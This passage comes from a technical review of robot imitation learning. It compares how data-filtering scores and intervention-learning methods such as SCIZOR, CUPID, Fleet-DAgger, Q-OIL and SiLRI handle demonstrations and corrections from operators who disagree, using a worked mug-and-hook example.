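| Score and data | Share removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIZOR, robomimic Can and Square | 29.6% | 56.9% | 62.3% |
| SCIZOR, Open X-Embodiment | 15.8% | 20.0% | 28.1% |
| SCIZOR, Sirius-Fleet | 7.9% | 46.7% | 79.6% |
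| CUPID, taking a book from a shelf | 50% | 44% | 84% |
| Spectral power, older adults opening a microwave | 40% | 15% | 38% |

Open X-Embodiment is a collection of over a million robot runs from many laboratories. Sirius-Fleet contains 1,500 runs of a physical robot with human interventions, and it is the only correction data in either table. It also accounts for most of SCIZOR's published average improvement of 15.4 percentage points. Without it, the average would be about 7 points.

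The Sirius-Fleet gain is large for so little data removed. Zhang and colleagues chose their removal thresholds on the other two datasets, so they didn't tune them on Sirius-Fleet, where the gain was largest. Removing the same amount of data based only on poor progress gave 64.2%, and based only on repetition gave 63.3%, so both criteria contributed. DemInf, which removes whole runs, trailed SCIZOR by 19.2 points. On robomimic, where skill differs more between people than within a run, SCIZOR did not beat DemInf.

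The microwave test involved five older adults, four of them aged 79 to 86. Each gave 15 to 20 full demonstrations, and Sojib and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a large pretrained policy for each person. Filtering with the spectral score improved all five policies in 20 trials each, but one went from 3 successes to 11 and another only from 2 to 3. The researchers never pooled the demonstrations, so the test is evidence about removing a person's bad attempts and doesn't show whether to remove all of a person's data.

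Demo-SCORE's reported gain of 15–35 percentage points comes from simulation, where only some of the demonstrations were human. On the square-peg task, Chen and colleagues mixed one skilled person's demonstrations with ones from scripted controllers that gripped the nut differently. The method removed 16% to 67% of the data, depending on the mixture, and average success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. The simulated peg-insertion task had no human demonstrations.

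Demo-SCORE gained 15 to 40 points on four physical tasks with human demonstrations, with 30 trials per policy. The researchers had deliberately varied the grasps in these demonstrations. A fifth task, filling a cup with jellybeans, used 124 crowdsourced demonstrations and 100 from experts. The robot's success rate on this task rose from 0% to 20% after filtering.

### When filtering hurts

Filtering can delete the better of two solutions. Agia and colleagues recorded 80 demonstrations of sliding a box under a shelf and 40 of lifting it into position first. They then shifted the weight inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on unfiltered data slid the box every time and always failed. DemInf gave low scores to many of the lifting demonstrations because they varied more, and the policy trained on its selection still relied on sliding. CUPID linked the failures to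 the sliding demonstrations, and its policies succeeded in 84–88% of trials.

Demo-SCORE couldn't be used here because its classifier must be trained on some successful runs. The box test also shows that an engineer may not know which solution is better until conditions change. For example, a left-side grasp that looks untidy with the current mugs could be the only one that works with next month's.

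Removing data can also leave too little to train on. Hejna and colleagues recorded a pen-in-cup task in which half the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes. A policy trained on the half that DemInf selected did much better than one trained on a random half, but slightly worse than one trained on the full set. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this harder task needed more examples, even poor ones, for the policy to learn to interpret its images.

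For one of the older adults, filtering with DemInf cut successes from 7 to 3 in 20 trials. With so few trials, the drop could be chance. The drops with CUPID on Layman2 are less likely to be chance because they are averaged over three training runs.

Demonstrations that include recoveries aren't always worth keeping. Agia and colleagues had 160 demonstrations of a rope-tying task in four quality levels, and the lower levels included retries and recoveries. Their data selection method, CUPID, doesn't use quality labels, but it mostly kept the cleaner demonstrations, and success rose by an average of 38% across its two ways of selecting data. If the robot can finish a precise task without mistakes, examples of fumbling may hurt more than the recoveries in them help.

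### What these scores would do to interventions

A score that rewards consistency may remove recoveries, because they are rare, slow and unlike the rest of the data. The mug example shows that the outcome depends on how often the same recovery occurs.

Suppose each of the 200 runs has 100 steps, giving the 18,000 robot steps and 2,000 human steps assumed earlier. An exact version of DemInf's score would give each step

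log₂(share of this action in this state ÷ share of this action in the whole log)

Backing away makes up a third of the labels between the thresholds but only 5% of the whole log, so each such step scores +2.7. Moving forward makes up two-thirds of the labels there but 90% of the log, so it scores −0.4. Averaging over whole runs gives:

| Type of run | Number of runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
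| Permissive operator, no takeover | 60 | 0.04 bits |
| Cautious operator, early takeover | 100 | 0.41 bits |
| Permissive operator, late takeover | 40 | 1.08 bits |

The filter would keep the late recoveries, because the operator repeats the same unusual action in the same unusual place 40 times. It would first remove the 60 runs in which the robot managed alone, which are the only evidence that the cautious operator's takeovers were often unnecessary.

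DemInf would give a lower score to a recovery that happens only once. It estimates the score from nearest neighbours, and an isolated step has none nearby, so the search takes in many unrelated actions. A cut based on this score could delete the only rescue from a jammed gripper while keeping forty rescues that resemble one another.

The other scores have different weaknesses on correction data:

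- Spectral power penalises length. If two runs cover similar positions, one with 115 steps scores about 32% worse than one with 100, even if the extra 15 steps were a necessary part of a late recovery.
- Demo-SCORE gives low scores to states that usually lead to failure, which is where deep recoveries begin. Suppose the classifier gives ordinary states a 90% chance of success and states above a risk of 0.7 a 20% chance. A run with 25 steps of deep recovery averages 72.5%, so a threshold of 80% would remove it.
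- CUPID can value a recovery properly only if the test runs reach a similar situation. If a jam occurs in one run out of 50, there is a 60% chance that 25 test runs contain none.

SCIZOR could also discard good corrections. A robot backing out of trouble returns to a position that looks like an earlier one, so the network may detect no progress. The published formula also adds part of each step's score to the steps after it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as penalizing the actions that led to a bad state, but the formula as written penalizes the actions that come after it. In an intervention, those actions are the operator's corrections.

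Even so, SCIZOR had its largest gain on the interventions in Sirius-Fleet. It may have removed mostly idle or repetitive steps, or the loss of corrections may have been small by comparison. An engineer could check by counting the removed steps separately for human control, the seconds before each takeover and the rest of the autonomous segments, and then by operator.

### Choosing between labels instead of removing a person

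*MEGA-DAgger* (Sun, Yang and Mangharam, 2023) extends HG-DAgger to several imperfect driving experts, so it learns from takeovers rather than full demonstrations. It filters unsafe demonstrations out of new data before adding the rest to the training set. When experts give conflicting labels for similar observations, it compares the experts on measures suited to the driving situation and uses the label of the one who does better.

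In autonomous racing experiments, the resulting policy could outperform both the experts themselves and policies trained with HG-DAgger. A policy can outperform all of its experts if each is best in different situations, such as one on corners and another when overtaking. Removing all of the weaker expert's data would also remove the examples from situations where that expert is better.

In the mug example, the result would depend on what the engineer counts as better. Between the two operators' thresholds, measuring distance from the hook would favour the cautious operator, while measuring speed would favour the permissive one. If the safety filter excluded every state near the hook, it would also delete all the late recoveries. Racing has accepted measures of success, such as avoiding crashes and making progress round the track, but a fleet's engineer would have to decide how many seconds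 of delay to accept to avoid one broken mug.

### Removing a whole operator

There is some reason to judge a step partly by the run it belongs to. When Zhang and colleagues left the run's average out of SCIZOR's score, success on robomimic's Can task fell from 87.3% to 81.3%. An operator's average over many runs might be informative in the same way, particularly if the operator has recorded too little data to judge run by run.

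The evidence for dropping operators is weaker. Robomimic assigns skill labels to groups of operators, so keeping the half with the highest labels in the comparison above was nearly the same as dropping the two weakest operators. This helped on Can but not on Square. In the shirt-folding experiment, the policy trained on one operator's data completed fewer trials than the policy trained on everyone's.

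Both results come from full demonstrations. With interventions, different operators cover different states:

| Operator removed | What the training data lose |
|---|---|
| Cautious | Early corrections, made before the robot is in serious trouble |
| Permissive | Recoveries from high risk, and runs showing that the robot could have coped alone |

An overall success rate can hide either loss. Suppose 5% of runs reach high risk, and removing the permissive operator cuts the robot's success in those runs from 80% to 40%. Overall success then falls by only two percentage points. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% would take about 2,200 trials per policy. If every trial started at high risk, about 25 per policy would be enough to detect the loss.

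An engineer could test for these losses directly by comparing policies on held-out runs from each operator. The engineer sets aside a fifth of each operator's runs, then trains four policies on the remaining data: one on all of it, one without the cautious operator's data, one without the permissive operator's data, and one with the same number of human steps removed at random. Including the last policy helps separate the effect of losing a particular operator's data from the effect of having less data.

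Each policy then predicts the human actions in the set-aside runs, with errors broken down by operator and risk level. If the policy trained without the permissive operator is much worse at risk levels above 0.7, it has probably lost the late recoveries along with that operator's data. Prediction error alone isn't enough to decide whether to remove an operator, because a policy will usually be worse at predicting an operator it never trained on, even a clumsy one.

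The engineer therefore also needs robot trials from matched starting positions at low, medium and high risk. Removing the cautious operator's data may cause more runs that start at low risk to drift towards the hook, while removing the permissive operator's data may cause the robot to back away from approaches it could have completed, or fail to recover once it is in trouble. If a robot trained without one operator's data does no worse at any level of risk than one trained after the random cut, the engineer can reasonably leave that operator's data out of the next round of training.

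## Can disagreement between operators be reduced at collection or settled by task results?

Weighting and curation act on disagreements already in the log. An engineer can also try to prevent disagreements by giving operators common rules or letting the robot decide when to call for help. Or the engineer can let the robot try different behaviours and keep those that complete the task, no matter who suggested them.

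### A written procedure for taking over

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, wrote down when a person should intervene while a robot arm learns by reinforcement learning. They had noticed that stepping in at every minor mistake made the policy rely on human help and slowed its training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For the first three to five runs, the operator controls the robot throughout and completes the task.
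2. After that, if the robot deviates severely, for example by heading away from the object it should approach, the operator leaves it alone until the run times out.
3. If the robot deviates severely twice at the same place, the operator steps in on the next run, at the earliest point where the deviation began.
4. If the robot fails five runs in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

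These rules replace a personal risk threshold with a count of past failures. In the mug example, both operators would let the handle drift on the first two approaches and take over as soon as it drifted on the third. But they would still have to agree on what counts as severe. The cautious operator might consider a drift severe if it peaks at a risk of 0.5 and then corrects itself, while the permissive one might not. The second step also produces failures on purpose, which is tolerable with a practice object but not with a customer's glassware.

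Zhao, Jin and colleagues offer the procedure as a guideline, acknowledging that operators can't follow it strictly in practice. For consistency, they had the same operator supervise every learning method they compared on a given task. They don't report comparing training with and without the procedure, or checking whether two people who follow it take over at similar moments. An engineer could easily run the second check by showing recorded runs to two groups, giving only one the rules, and comparing how widely each group's takeover times spread.

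### Steering people towards the existing data

Written rules about timing leave people free to perform the task in different ways. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, tried to reduce those differences, mainly with full demonstrations. They start with demonstrations from one proficient operator and train five networks on them. When a new person demonstrates the task, the system scores each action. In familiar states, where the five networks roughly agree, the score is

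compatibility = 1 − min((policy's action − person's action)² ÷ λ, 1)

In unfamiliar states the score is always 1, because the policy has something to learn there. The parameter λ sets how much difference is tolerated. With λ = 0.4, the value for robomimic's Square task, a squared difference of 0.1 scores 0.75, and one of 0.4 or more scores 0.

Participants first watch five runs in the original operator's style. While they demonstrate, an indicator shows green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of actions score zero, the system rejects the demonstration and shows the participant the three worst stretches next to similar moments from the original data, and the participant tries again.

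Gandhi and colleagues added five to ten new demonstrations per person to the original data and retrained the policy:

| Task | Original data only | Unguided additions | Unguided, then filtered | Guided additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut on a peg (simulated) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Egg from pan to plate (physical) | 60.0% | 30.0% | not reported | 85.0% |

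Filtering the unguided data afterwards hardly helped. One likely reason is that filtering only shrinks the dataset, while guidance replaces bad demonstrations with usable ones. Practice may also explain part of the gain from guidance, because in the hammer and egg tasks the same four people gave unguided demonstrations first and guided ones second. The nut task avoids this problem because its 16 participants were split at random between the two conditions, but it had the smallest gain.

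Differences between operators can make a policy fail even when each operator's method works. In the egg task, the original operator tilted the pan forwards, and an unguided participant tilted it sideways. Either movement can slide an egg onto a plate, but a policy trained on both moved sideways and forwards, and failed. These policies gave one action per state, so some averaging was likely. Yet in the simulated tasks, neither a policy that could represent two actions nor a recurrent policy reliably did better. The recurrent policy's success rate on the hammer task fell from 43.3% to 8.7% after the least compatible operator's demonstrations were added to the data. Diffusion policies, which came a year later, might handle such differences better.

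The system can be faulted for treating the first operator's way as the right one. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this with a breakfast example, in which the system guides everyone away from pouring the milk first if the original demonstrators poured the cereal first. Similarly, a fleet whose first operator grasped mugs from the left would collect few right-side grasps, however good they were. The method also depends on people complying with its guidance. An operator who has just stopped a robot from dropping a glass cannot repeat that correction the way a study participant can repeat a failed demonstration.

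The indicator can also mislead during interventions, because an operator usually takes over when the policy is wrong, and a policy can be confidently wrong. In the mug example, the squared difference between the robot's action (+1) and the cautious operator's (−1) is 4, ten times the tolerance, so the indicator would turn red just as the operator prevented a collision.

Gandhi and colleagues checked whether feedback discourages people from correcting the robot. In a small test with HG-DAgger-style interventions, guided participants stepped in about as often as unguided ones, and guidance gave better policies for three of the four participants. This is encouraging, but guidance could still change the timing or content of interventions without changing their number.

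### Letting the robot choose the moment

If the robot calls for help, the operator's own takeover threshold matters less. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives every robot a priority score at every step and sends free operators to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if an operator is free. Each operator stays with a robot for a minimum time to avoid switching back and forth.

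In their preferred version, robots that need a physical reset come first. Next come robots in states where an ensemble of networks disagrees about what to do, and then robots with a high estimated risk of getting stuck. Early in training, the system instead leaves stuck robots idle, so that people can spend their time teaching the others. Hoque and colleagues measure the result as

return on human effort = (operators ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

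Across experiments that included 100 simulated robots, the method's return was up to 8.8 times higher than the alternatives', so the choice of which robot to help can matter a lot. But this result is not evidence about operators who correct differently, because the underlying model excludes such differences.

TimelyDAgger also adjusts when a robot calls for help. Zhao, Li and colleagues record the internal signals that a vision-language-action model passes to the part that generates movements. From successful demonstrations, they find the main directions in which these signals vary. On a new run, the alarm score measures the part of the current signal that those directions can't reproduce. The robot calls for help when the score exceeds a threshold γ.

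The first value of γ comes from a separate set of successful runs. The engineer notes the highest score in each run and sets γ so that only a chosen share of them, say 5%, would have raised an alarm. After each intervention, the system updates the threshold:

new γ = old γ × e^(−βy)

Here y is 1 if the takeover looked late, −1 if it looked early and 0 otherwise, and β sets the size of the change. With β = 0.1, each late takeover lowers the threshold by about 10%, so the robot calls the operator sooner on later runs.

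The resulting policies did best in 13 of 15 combinations of simulated task and model. With the same number of expert actions, they succeeded 70% of the time on average across all 15, compared with 52% for Diff-DAgger's alarm, 49% for complete demonstrations, and 47% for a rule that waited for a failure. Because the failure rule stood in for human supervisors, the comparison shows that this alarm beats a very permissive rule, but it doesn't show whether the alarm beats attentive people.

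Both systems standardise when a person takes over, but not what the person does next. One operator can still back the mug out while another lifts it. In TimelyDAgger, these habits can also affect the timing of takeovers. The cautious operator's retreat always looks like a late takeover, so it lowers γ. The permissive operator's lift neither reverses the movement nor matches what the policy would have done, so it leaves γ unchanged. A threshold shared by the whole fleet would then depend on which operators answered the calls.

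The alarm also has a level of caution, which the engineer sets by choosing how many false alarms to accept. Some failures will raise no alarm because they look familiar to the robot. If operators may step in anyway, their interventions in those cases will again depend on their own thresholds.

### Using takeovers as hints

Once people have given conflicting corrections, trial and error can show which ones work. Q-OIL, the algorithm from Teegavarapu and colleagues, gives human steps a bonus in one value estimate and trains a second on task reward alone. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

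task value ← task reward + γ × task value of the next step

optimistic value ← task reward + bonus + γ × task value of the next step

In these formulas, γ is the discount on future rewards, not an alarm threshold. The bonus is 0.025 for a human step and zero for a robot step, and completing the task earns 1. The policy favours actions with a high optimistic value, and a weak imitation term also pulls it towards the human's actions.

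The second formula uses the task value for the next step so that bonuses don't accumulate across steps. If it used the optimistic value instead, with γ = 0.99, the ten human steps of a cautious correction could add up to 0.24 to the value of the robot action that provoked the takeover, almost a quarter of the reward for success. A permissive operator's 25-step rescue could add up to 0.55, so the robot would be rewarded more for getting into deeper trouble. In simulation, a version with one combined estimate did worse as the bonus grew, while Q-OIL's success was stable over a fifty-fold range of bonuses.

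Teegavarapu and colleagues tested Q-OIL with four participants, who supervised six learning methods on robomimic's Lift and Can tasks in 48 training runs. Q-OIL reached the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the methods it was compared with. RLIF, which penalises the robot for takeovers, failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 steps on Lift and 12,000 on Can. HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method that adds human actions to the robot's experience without a bonus, also failed to learn within these limits.

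Each run had one supervisor, so Q-OIL never had to learn from several people at once. A simulation with corrections of different quality gives indirect support for using it with unequal operators. Most methods, including plain imitation, did well when the corrections came from a perfect expert, and Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest experts.

The algorithm also improved a pretrained model on two tasks for a two-armed robot. The pretrained model stayed fixed, and the robot learned small adjustments to its movements. The comparison method had the same imitation term and task reward, but no bonus:

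| Task | Without bonus | Q-OIL | Trials per method | Training time under human control, without bonus / Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 30 | 25.2% / 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 10 | 23.8% / 10.7% |

The difference in the bottle result, 15 successes against none, is far too large to be luck in the test trials, but the coffee result, 7 against 3, could be luck (p = 0.18 by Fisher's exact test). However, the bottle figures seem to come from one training run per method, and two runs of the same algorithm on a physical robot can produce quite different results.

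### Imitating people only where they are consistent

Q-OIL gives every human step the same bonus. SiLRI, the learning method that Zhao, Jin and colleagues tested under their written procedure, instead changes the strength of imitation from state to state. It fits a model of the human's behaviour that gives an average action and a spread for each state. Where the human acts consistently, the robot has to stay close to the average. Where the human's actions vary, as they tend to in precise movements, the robot can follow its own estimate of what leads to success. Training minimises

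(−value of the robot's action + λ × squared distance from the average human action) ÷ (1 + λ)

A separate network sets λ for each state. Training raises λ while the squared distance exceeds six times the spread plus 0.1, and lowers it otherwise. Six is the number of directions in which the arm can move or turn. Imitation gets 75% of the weight when λ = 3 and 23% when λ = 0.3. On a cabinet-opening task, the average λ quickly rose above 1 and later settled at about 0.3, so the robot imitated first and then relied more on its own results.

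The benefit was clearest when the robot had to hang a decorative knot on a small hook, a task people found fiddly. SiLRI reached a steady 100% success after 60 minutes, while HG-DAgger, which copies every correction, fell to 40% as more poor corrections entered its data. In another test, the researchers moved a bin just as the robot reached for its lid. SiLRI still closed the lid in 14 of 15 trials, while HG-DAgger did so in 1.

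Zhao, Jin and colleagues also compared two operators on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps per successful run and the unskilled one 125. Each supervised separate training runs. Near the end of the hour, SiLRI's success rate averaged about 74%. HG-DAgger's averaged 63%, and the lower end of its confidence interval dropped to 40%. An interval based on two training runs is very rough, but the difference between the methods is in the same direction as in the knot result.

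Nobody has tested SiLRI on pooled corrections, where the spread would include disagreement between people as well as each person's own inconsistency. A simplified case with one direction of movement suggests what would happen. The tolerance is then the spread plus 0.1:

| Human labels at an obstacle | Average | Tolerance | Squared distance, right (+1) | Squared distance, left (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
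| Half right, half left | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four-fifths right, one-fifth left | +0.6 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 2.56 |

If operators split evenly between the two routes, both are within SiLRI's tolerance and task results can decide between them. But if they split four to one against the left route, SiLRI pulls the robot away from it, even if it is the better route. A bad habit that every operator shares would be worse still, because SiLRI makes the robot copy operators closely when they differ little. Like ILEED, SiLRI has the weakness of treating consistency as a sign of quality.

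In the mug example, the only human steps between the two thresholds are the cautious operator's retreats. Their spread is close to zero, so SiLRI would hold the robot to that behaviour unless the value estimate favoured another action strongly enough. The permissive operator's approval would affect training only through the outcomes of the runs.

### When every correction counts as good

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses task results to label actions rather than to limit imitation. A value function learns from past runs to predict how many steps remain before success. Actions that lead to sufficiently better results than predicted get the label "positive", and the rest get "negative". The policy takes this label as an extra input, and the engineer sets it to "positive" when running the robot, much as with the quality scores in *π0.7*.

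Amin and colleagues label all human corrections positive, whatever the value function estimates. They call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also write that even expert operators can't guarantee interventions of consistent quality.

When operators are unequal, the exemption removes the protection where it would be most useful. A correction that lines up the mug at once gets the same label as one that knocks the rack three times. About three in ten interventions in the Q-OIL study set the robot back, and this rule would label them all good. The policy would then tend to reproduce them when the engineer asks for its best behaviour.

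The rule also leaves disagreements about caution in the data. Suppose the value function labels the 1,200 forward steps from the permissive operator's 60 untouched runs as positive, and that operator's other 800 forward steps as negative. The value function's labels reflect how the runs ended, but the rule labels the cautious operator's 1,000 backward steps positive without using the value function. A robot asked for positive actions would then go forward about 55% of the time, the same mixture that *RaC*'s filter produced.

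One argument for the exemption is that people often intervene in unusual states, where the value function has few outcomes to learn from, and a mistaken negative label would waste a good correction. Amin and colleagues say they found the exemption useful. An engineer with a mixed team could compare it with a milder rule, which labels a correction positive unless the estimated value clearly drops from takeover to handback.

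The complete method more than doubled successful runs per hour on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Those policies learned from both autonomous runs and corrections, so the gains can't be credited to the corrections or to how they were labelled.

### The price of learning from results

All three methods need to know reliably whether the robot succeeded. In SiLRI, a classifier uses the robot's data to label the task complete or incomplete, and a "complete" label ends the run. Zhao, Jin and colleagues warn that a classifier with 95% precision in offline tests can still make many errors in use. Their operator therefore corrects the classifier with a foot pedal, and it retrains on the corrections. Small error rates add up when the classifier checks every step. If it wrongly reports success once in a thousand steps,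 about 10% of 100-step runs will contain a false success.

Amin and colleagues have people judge each run on several aspects of quality. This works for tasks a classifier would struggle with, but raters can disagree just as operators do. One may accept a slightly crooked fold that another rejects.

Training also takes robot time. SiLRI's tasks took 40 to 65 minutes each, with a person present throughout. Hanging the knot took at least an hour of training, although an unskilled person can do it by remote control after a few minutes of practice. A fleet can spread this time over many robots, but someone still has to reset the objects between runs.

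Operators also have to let the robot fail, because if they take over early, the data won't show which drifts are dangerous. Failures do little harm when the robot is handling a plastic mug inside a fenced workspace. With hot liquids or people nearby, the engineer may have to collect failures in simulation or leave the question unsettled.

### What a success signal leaves out

Even a perfect success signal doesn't settle how careful the robot should be. Suppose that carrying on towards the hook succeeds 60% of the time, and that backing away and trying again takes 20 extra steps but always works. Reinforcement learning with a discount treats a later success as worth less, and the published settings lead to opposite answers:

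| Discount per step | Value of a success 20 steps later | Value of carrying on | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (SiLRI) | 0.54 | 0.60 | Carry on |
| 0.99 (Q-OIL's main setting) | 0.82 | 0.60 | Back away |

The table ignores SiLRI's small penalty for each step. *π\*0.6* uses no discount, but subtracts one point per step and a fixed penalty for failure. Backing away is then better if the failure penalty exceeds 50 points, since a 40% chance of losing 50 points is an average loss of 20 points, the same as for 20 extra steps. In each case, the choice between the cautious and the permissive operator depends on a number that the engineer may have set only to make training stable.

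Near misses are harder to include in the reward, because a robot gets the same reward whether it clears the hook by a millimetre or by five centimetres. In the coffee task, a run counted as a success if at least half of the beans landed in the beaker, so the reward didn't distinguish a clean pour from one that spilled a third of them. A cautious operator may have kept the robot further from the hook to allow for things that never happened during training, such as a heavier mug or a bumped table.

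An engineer can build some of this into the definition of success. In one shirt-folding test, Amin and colleagues counted a fold only if the collar faced up, and a trial with the mug could similarly count only if the mug never touched the hook. A penalty for passing within two centimetres of the hook would go further, but someone has to choose that distance, and the operators would probably disagree on it. RLIF avoids specifying a distance, but its standard depends on which operator is supervising the robot.
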